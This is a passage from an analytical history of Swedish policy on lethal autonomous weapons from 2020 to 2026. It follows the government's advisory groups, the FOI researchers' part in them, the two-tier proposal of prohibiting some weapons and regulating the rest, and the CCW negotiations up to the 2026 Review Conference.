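On 9 November 2020 the Foreign Ministry appointed a second group, chaired by Eva Walder, a former disarmament ambassador. Eight of its 11 members, including Ahlström, had also sat in the first group. Hagström was the only member from FOI. The ministry asked the group to collect all its members' views and to aim for a report that everyone could support. After eight online meetings, all 11 put their names to the report to Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen of 14 April 2021, though they said they did not agree on everything.

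Individual members wrote the background sections and were solely responsible for them. Hagström's section is therefore the best evidence of what an FOI researcher told the government in these years. He repeats his warnings against describing machines in human terms and against technical definitions, which soon go out of date. He expects munitions with sensors to become more common, and notes that sensors and computers can help soldiers distinguish between targets.

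Hagström then goes further than in 2016, when he had mainly asked for a better debate. He argues that nobody can take responsibility for an attack without being able to foresee its consequences sufficiently. Predictability is therefore crucial, and regulation can set requirements for it. Because predictability depends on more than the software, the requirements have to cover the technical system, the organisation, the operators and the situations in which they may use the weapon.

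Suppose an army wants a drone that circles over an area and attacks enemy radar stations. The army would have to show that the technical system's software recognises its intended targets and ignores other radars. It would also have to establish who in the organisation may order a launch and who answers for it. The operators would need training that includes the conditions in which the drone fails. The rules for its use would set how long it may search, over how large an area and in what kind of fighting. A drone that passed every technical test could still fail if the army sent it over a city with a civilian airport.

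Hagström thinks that lawmakers could write such requirements without technical language, and that reviewers could also use them under Article 36. This answers only part of Musco Eklund's worry that states had no shared idea of control precise enough to regulate, because "to a sufficient extent" leaves open how much foresight is enough. Hagström explains what a rule could usefully require if states wanted one, but he does not say that Sweden should seek a treaty.

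Major Mikael Blomberg presented the Armed Forces' view. He rejected a general ban as neither effective nor suited to its purpose, because nobody can say at what point automation makes a system autonomous, or when a dangerous civilian machine such as a self-driving car becomes a weapon. But he also wrote that fighting without meaningful human control cannot be justified militarily, because commanders want only the effects they intend. He therefore argued that any regulation should focus on that control.

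This gave the military and the peace movement a common term, and nearly the whole group wanted Sweden to use it. The agreement was more limited than it seemed, because Sweden and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to which the Women's International League belongs, still disagreed about whether control before launch is enough.

Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI brought the most detailed material on this point, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the SIPRI–ICRC study he had co-written. SIPRI (2020) presented it on 2 June 2020 as practical guidance on where governments should place controls. The study finds that existing law indirectly requires human control, because it calls for some assessments that people cannot leave to a machine. It describes controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its surroundings, and controls that let the user supervise the weapon and step in. Boulanin and his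 colleagues expected most situations to need all three. Ahlström had summarised these ideas in his own study a week before SIPRI published them.

### Four options and a route in steps

The Walder group saw four options for Sweden. Sweden could keep working in the GGE as before and decide later what kind of rule it wanted. It could seek some form of regulation, starting with a political declaration and a code of conduct and moving on to a binding CCW protocol. It could press for a CCW protocol that banned unlawful LAWS. Or it could support a ban negotiated outside the CCW, either in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, or in a separate conference.

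The group recommended that the CCW parties first adopt a declaration and a code of conduct, preferably at the review conference planned for December 2021. The GGE could then draft a protocol containing either a ban or clear regulation. Sweden should look for another forum only if the CCW route was no longer workable. The group did not say how long Sweden should wait before deciding that, which was a weakness because the talks were already delayed. The GGE had held only one of its two sessions planned for 2020. The CCW parties' annual meeting had not taken place that year, and Russia had blocked a plan to hold it in January 2021.

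The group also outlined a treaty. It would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with distinction, proportionality and precaution. For other autonomous weapons, it would require states to keep human control throughout the weapon's life, with a clear chain of command and predictable use. This is close to the "two-tier approach" that later became prominent in Geneva. The group wanted to exempt research on LAWS for defence or protection. Österdahl notes that it is unclear whether the exemption would cover research on weapons that might turn out to be unlawful. The exemption could be a large loophole, since most governments describe their military research as defensive.

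### What would make a ban effective?

Ahlström's study had set three demanding conditions for a ban: it must bind the states able to develop the weapons, everyone must agree on which weapons it covers, and compliance must be verifiable. Some members of the Walder group shared this view. The group observed that treaties against nuclear proliferation and nuclear testing work because inspectors can trace fissile material and detect explosions. Autonomy leaves no such trace because it consists largely of software, and much of the same technology is used in civilian products.

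Other members wanted to judge a ban over a longer period. They argued that states that refuse to join at first may join later or follow the rules without joining. They cited the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never entered into force but which states largely respect.

According to Ahlström, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines had 164 parties in 2020 and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions had 108, but the United States, Russia, China and India had joined neither. He took this as a sign that such treaties are hardly effective. Agnes Hellström, who chaired the peace organisation Svenska Freds, drew the opposite conclusion in *Killer robots* (2021), an article by the Swedish development association FUF. She argued that the stigma created by the cluster munitions ban had greatly reduced investment in the weapons, even though the United States and Russia had not joined. She gave no figures,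 and members of the Walder group disagreed about how well that treaty had worked.

Even if Hellström is right about cluster munitions, the lesson may not apply to autonomous weapons, because stigma depends on people knowing who has broken the rule. Investigators can photograph an unexploded bomblet in a field, but it is much harder to prove that a weapon chose its own target. The Israeli Harop, for example, can work under an operator's control or search by itself, and its wreckage might not show which it was doing.

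But requiring a ban to be verifiable is too strict. Ahlström was content to rely on the proportionality rule, although nobody can inspect a commander's judgement of proportionality either. His own proposals, the consensus document and the ban on certain anti-personnel weapons, would be just as hard to verify. Requiring that every capable state be bound also lets the governments most opposed to a ban decide whether Sweden can support one.

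In October 2020 the Foreign Ministry's press service told the Swedish magazine Syre that Sweden had two reservations about supporting a ban: the ban must make clear which weapons it covered, and it must include the states able to develop them. Klugman (2021), the magazine's reporter, writes that Janine Alm Ericson, the Green Party's foreign policy spokesperson, objected that the governing parties had agreed on no such reservations. Linde then told parliament that a ban should cover as many states as possible, including those trying to develop the weapons, but that these states need not actively support its drafting (Klugman, 2021).

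A treaty binds only the states that join it, so Linde's answer makes sense only if reluctant states join later. This is close to the argument that a ban should be judged over time. When Klugman asked what Sweden would do if the United States and Russia did not join, the ministry replied that there was no finished proposal to take a position on.

### The criticism of Swedish passivity

The peace organisations thought Sweden was using these conditions as a reason to do nothing. In *Grejen med mördarrobotar*, a booklet for the Swedish section of the Women's International League, Irsten (2021) acknowledges that the government's direction was clear but argues that Sweden had not acted on it. Thirty states, not including Sweden, had called for a ban by February 2021. Daan Kayser of PAX told Klugman that Sweden had also been absent when about ten countries, including Germany, Austria and Brazil,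 jointly described the rules they wanted. Hellström also called Sweden passive. She thought its support would help create a norm, and that other countries would find it harder to act if Sweden did not.

Irsten was a member of both working groups and signed the April report. She could therefore accept the stepwise route, though she had not necessarily withdrawn her criticism. In May 2021 she suggested to FUF that Sweden was listening to allies such as the United States and protecting its arms industry, as she believed it had done at first over cluster munitions. That is possible, but she was drawing a comparison with earlier cases, not reporting something she had seen in the groups.

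The campaigners also cited a 28-country poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Opposition to weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement was strongest in Sweden, at 76 per cent. The result shows strong public unease but is less useful for deciding what a treaty should contain, since a BONUS shell arguably fits the poll's description once it is in the air.

Some of the peace movement's reasons for a ban are separate from the dispute about existing law. Svenska Freds' *10 skäl att förbjuda mördarrobotar* (2020) repeats the worry that governments may start wars more readily, and adds that abandoned weapons could remain dangerous, as landmines do. Requiring weapons to deactivate themselves, as the 1907 rule did, could deal with abandoned weapons without a general ban.

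The Foreign Ministry answered that Sweden was taking a leading role in finding a way to an effective ban. It also wanted clarity about which weapons a ban would cover, so as not to harm the defence of countries with legitimate advanced systems, "including Sweden". Sweden had joined the "friends of the chair", a group of states assisting the GGE's chair, in 2019. In 2020 it submitted comments on the guiding principles and, that November, took part in a ministerial conference. These steps helped the talks but did not commit Sweden to a particular treaty. The charge of inactivity was therefore exaggerated, but the complaint that Sweden was not leading the effort for a ban was fair.

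### How much of this came from FOI?

FOI staff held three of the 13 places in the first group and one of the 11 in the second, and Hagström sat in both. Their membership shows that the ministry wanted their knowledge, but not that their views prevailed. The first group did not agree on a text and the second signed a compromise, so neither group's conclusions can be attributed to FOI.

According to the April report to Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen, FOI and SIPRI had both received money from the Foreign Ministry for their work on the subject and thought they could draft a working paper on human control. The funding is evidence that the ministry wanted their advice, but weak evidence that the advice had influence. It could just as well have given the ministry some influence over what the researchers studied.

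Hagström's views had also reached parliament. *Autonoma vapensystem*, an interpellation (a formal question to a minister) in the Riksdag's 2017–18 session, cited his June 2016 article on the need for a structured debate. It was addressed to Margot Wallström, then foreign minister. The citation shows that a politician had read Hagström, but not that the government changed its mind.

FOI's work appears most clearly in an annex to Ahlström's study, which reproduces Musco Eklund's comparative table in Swedish and refers readers to her report for a deeper analysis. The annex also credits a similar table by the researcher Merel Ekelhof as a model. Ahlström's advice to the government thus drew on an FOI publication, but for its description of other people's positions. The government did not adopt Musco Eklund's conclusion that regulation would be premature, and her report was not among the background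 reports that the Walder group went through.

Ahlström's technical chapter closely follows Hagström's earlier arguments and uses the same unusual term, "design space". Hagström was also in the group. He or his FOI colleagues very probably supplied the chapter's substance, though Ahlström does not say who did.

The case for FOI influence is weaker for the comments that Sweden sent to the GGE on 30 August 2020. Sweden called for predictable and reliable weapons, trained operators and strictly technical language. It expected the type of target and limits on space and time to be important for human control. Hagström had argued for much of this, but SIPRI and the ICRC had recommended the same kinds of limits less than three months earlier, and the Armed Forces had their own reasons for wanting predictable weapons. Österdahl describes the comments in detail but attributes them to Sweden's permanent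 mission in Geneva and names no drafter.

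## Sweden's position and FOI's part in it, 2022–2026

In April 2021 the Walder group outlined a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In August 2022 Sweden and six other European governments proposed a similar structure to the GGE. Sweden had called a treaty premature in 2018. By 2025 it was ready to start negotiations, though it left open whether the result should be legally binding.

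### How the two tiers work

In August 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, in a *Working paper* (2022), asked the GGE to seek consensus on a "two-tier approach". Their starting point was what they saw as wide agreement that states should not develop or use LAWS that cannot comply with international law.

Under their proposal, a state would first determine whether a weapon operates "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". If so, the weapon falls in the prohibited tier, and the state must not develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use it.

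All other lethal weapons with autonomous features belong to the regulated tier. A state may have them if it reviews their legality, keeps "appropriate human control" over them throughout their life, preserves human responsibility and reduces the risks to safety and security.

The seven governments described human control stage by stage. During development, the state tests whether the weapon is reliable and predictable. For deployment, people define the mission, including its types of target and its limits in space and time. During use, they judge whether an attack respects distinction, proportionality and precaution, and they must approve any substantial change to the mission. They should be able to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible". At every stage, they need "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave foreseeably once activated.

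Four of the seven sponsors, Sweden, Finland, Norway and France, own the BONUS shell, and nobody can switch off its submunitions in the air. The governments needed the exception for deactivation so that they could accept a duty to supervise weapons without giving up the shell.

The exception could also be too broad. A state might invoke it for any weapon built without a radio link, even one that searches for hours. The sponsors did not say whether they intended a stricter reading, under which only weapons that could not carry such a link would qualify.

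The two tiers largely answer Sweden's 2018 objections that the ICRC's definition covered weapons long in service and that a ban must define what it prohibits. The regulated tier can be as broad as the ICRC's definition, since a state does not have to give up a weapon just because it falls within that tier. To define the prohibited tier, negotiators have to describe an absence of human control, but they do not have to say when automation becomes autonomy.

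However, the prohibited tier, as the seven governments worded it, covers almost nothing. They called LAWS that cannot comply with IHL "de facto prohibited", but the specific commitment they drafted for states covered only weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Nobody has such weapons, just as nobody had the weapons Sweden renounced in 2014 when it pledged to keep humans in the loop. A sentry gun that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would fall into the regulated tier if an officer within a chain of command chose when and where to activate it, because it would not be completely outside human control.

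### Sweden's submission to the Secretary-General

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Twenty-seven states had tabled the draft, including Germany, the Netherlands and Norway but not Sweden, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

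Sweden wanted to keep the work on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In March 2024, Dario Jovic of the Foreign Ministry told the GGE that the CCW was the appropriate forum (Sweden, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2024). He regretted that the CCW's parties had not given the group the 20 meeting days it had asked for that year.

Sweden set out its position most fully in a submission of 24 May 2024, which the United Nations published with those of other states. It again supported a two-tier approach, prohibiting some weapons and regulating others, but widened the prohibition. It said states should "expressly" prohibit every weapon whose use cannot comply with international law, whether or not the weapon is completely outside human control. This would cover, for example, a sentry gun that no army could use lawfully. The wider prohibition is close to the "effective ban" that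 the government had adopted as its aim in 2019–2020. For other weapons with autonomous features, Sweden wanted regulation but thought its form needed "further thought and elaboration".

Other governments took more definite positions. The Netherlands wanted a legally binding instrument, preferably a new CCW protocol. Its proposed prohibitions included weapons able to change their own task or rules of engagement without human approval. The United Kingdom saw no gap in existing law. Sweden agreed with the Netherlands that an explicit prohibition was needed, but did not insist on a treaty.

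On human control, Sweden called for weapons so predictable and reliable that operators "can always be certain" they will work as intended. No weapon could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, since even ordinary shells sometimes fail to explode. Hagström had said in 2018 that perfect predictability was impossible for autonomous weapons. The 2022 proposal's standard of "sufficient assurance" is more realistic, although someone still has to decide how much is sufficient.

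Sweden also acknowledged that states had yet to analyse and agree on exactly what human control requires. Musco Eklund had made a similar point in 2020 and called regulation premature, but Sweden now wanted regulation despite the same uncertainty. Sweden's position is defensible, provided that negotiators settle what human control means as they draft.

Sweden opposed "parallel processes" outside the CCW. It argued that the talks were slow because some states lacked political will, not because of their format, and that a separate treaty without the most important states would divide governments and undermine IHL. The first argument is weak. Unwilling states can hold up the CCW only because it decides by consensus, which is part of its format. The second is stronger, since a treaty adopted elsewhere would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Sweden still took part in the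 General Assembly's work. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it among the speakers on 12 May 2025.

### The chair's draft text

Meanwhile, the GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. Sweden supported the text in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 39 CCW parties and which three observer states also joined. The states called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW.

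This was a clear change from 2018, when Sweden preferred a political declaration. But the 39 parties referred only to an "instrument", which can also mean a non-binding document.

They also saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle. The phrase combines the American term "judgment" with the "control" that most other participants prefer. It also fits Sweden's argument since 2015 that the necessary degree of control depends on the context. States still disagreed about what the phrase required, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports a debate over its meaning at the same session.

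The GGE held its last two sessions under this mandate in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, places Sweden among the 26 most active countries at the March session, with at least five statements. By 4 September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had supported negotiations based on the text. Sweden did so in the 2025 joint statement.

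These states had endorsed versions of the text from before the final session began on 31 August, not the one that came out of it. The group agreed on a set of elements in September, but the final report was much weaker. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two states for gradually weakening the text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

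The GGE's mandate was about to end, so the CCW parties had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva how to continue. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a group that would negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Sweden was not a sponsor, although the proposal would keep the negotiations in the CCW, as Sweden wanted.

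The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Early in the week a clear majority supported a different proposal, to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, the supporters then gave way step by step during closed talks on Friday and through the night:

- They first discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then an ordinary protocol.
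- The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then lost the presumption.
- At about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
- By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

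On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate included neither tier of the two-tier approach that Sweden had supported since 2022. States may still write the tiers into the instrument, but any party can block them because decisions require consensus.

Løvold does not report what Sweden did in the closed talks. Sweden's declared position was that states should negotiate from the chair's text, so the conference achieved less than Sweden had asked for. In 2024, however, Sweden had said that an agreement would still be a step forward even if it fell short of some delegations' expectations. The new mandate does not oblige Russia or the United States to accept any rule, so it meets that standard only if continuing to talk counts as progress.

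Løvold thinks states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The Walder group had advised Sweden to do this only if the CCW route was no longer workable. The conference strengthens the case for going outside the CCW, because the majority gave up a binding protocol, explicit prohibitions and even the word "negotiate", and still did not secure a commitment to any rule. Sweden's objection that a treaty made elsewhere might not bind the main military powers remains valid, but the CCW has not bound them on autonomous weapons either.

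### The war in Ukraine and NATO

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Sweden's entry into NATO in 2024 could have changed how the government thinks about autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) describes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for these weapons. But Sweden mentioned neither the war in Ukraine nor NATO when it explained its policy on them in May 2024. It cited possible advantages, such as greater precision and the protection of civilians, and the difficulty of ensuring accountability and compliance with the law. In its *Swedish statement* (2025) to a General Assembly committee, Sweden said that the invasion had fundamentally changed its security outlook and led it to join NATO, but it did not mention autonomous weapons.

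The timing also suggests that the policy did not originate with the war. The Walder group had outlined the two tiers ten months before the invasion, and Ahlström had argued in 2020 that Sweden would need autonomous functions against a numerically superior attacker. The war may have made that argument more persuasive to Swedish policymakers, but Sweden has not said so in these statements.

### FOI's part after 2021

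Little has been documented about FOI's part in these decisions. Jovic, who spoke for Sweden in March 2024, came from the Foreign Ministry, and neither the 2022 proposal nor the 2024 submission credits the agency.

Some of the wording in the United Nations submission resembles Hagström's. Sweden warned that describing machines in human terms leads to false conclusions and asked states to use "only strictly technical terms". It also treated control as a matter of training, procedures and handling rules as well as technology, as he had in 2021. However, Sweden had already called for technical language and trained operators in its comments of August 2020, so the submission may simply repeat those comments.

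The 2022 working paper also covers most of the elements in Musco Eklund's FOI report, including accountability and limits on time and area, though it mentions ethics only in the proposed preamble. This overlap is weak evidence that her report influenced the paper, because she had collected those elements from positions that governments and organisations had already published.

FOI has continued to study military autonomy and AI. Navy Leaders' *Martin Hagstrom*, an undated conference profile, describes Hagstrom as a deputy research director who manages FOI's programme on unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems and supports the Armed Forces' research planning. His research also covers the regulation of autonomous weapons. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI Evaluates Autonomous Systems in Wargames* reports that FOI used wargames to study how autonomous systems affect military command.

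FOI has also published an introduction to multimodal models, AI systems that combine text, images and sound. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI highlights AI's opportunities and challenges*, co-author Edward Tjörnhammar thinks the models are promising for complex settings such as the battlefield but still need a lot of computing resources. The agency also noted that the models raise ethical questions.

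The Foreign Ministry meanwhile continued to fund research outside the agency. With its Dutch and Swiss counterparts, it paid for a SIPRI report (2025) on autonomous weapons policy. Another SIPRI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), compares such weapons with software that helps people choose targets. A program might pick out vehicles in drone footage and leave an officer to approve each strike. If the officer approves every suggestion within seconds, human control may be minimal. The Netherlands had addressed a similar problem in its 2024 submission by counting a weapon as autonomous if the human input after activation is "merely nominal".
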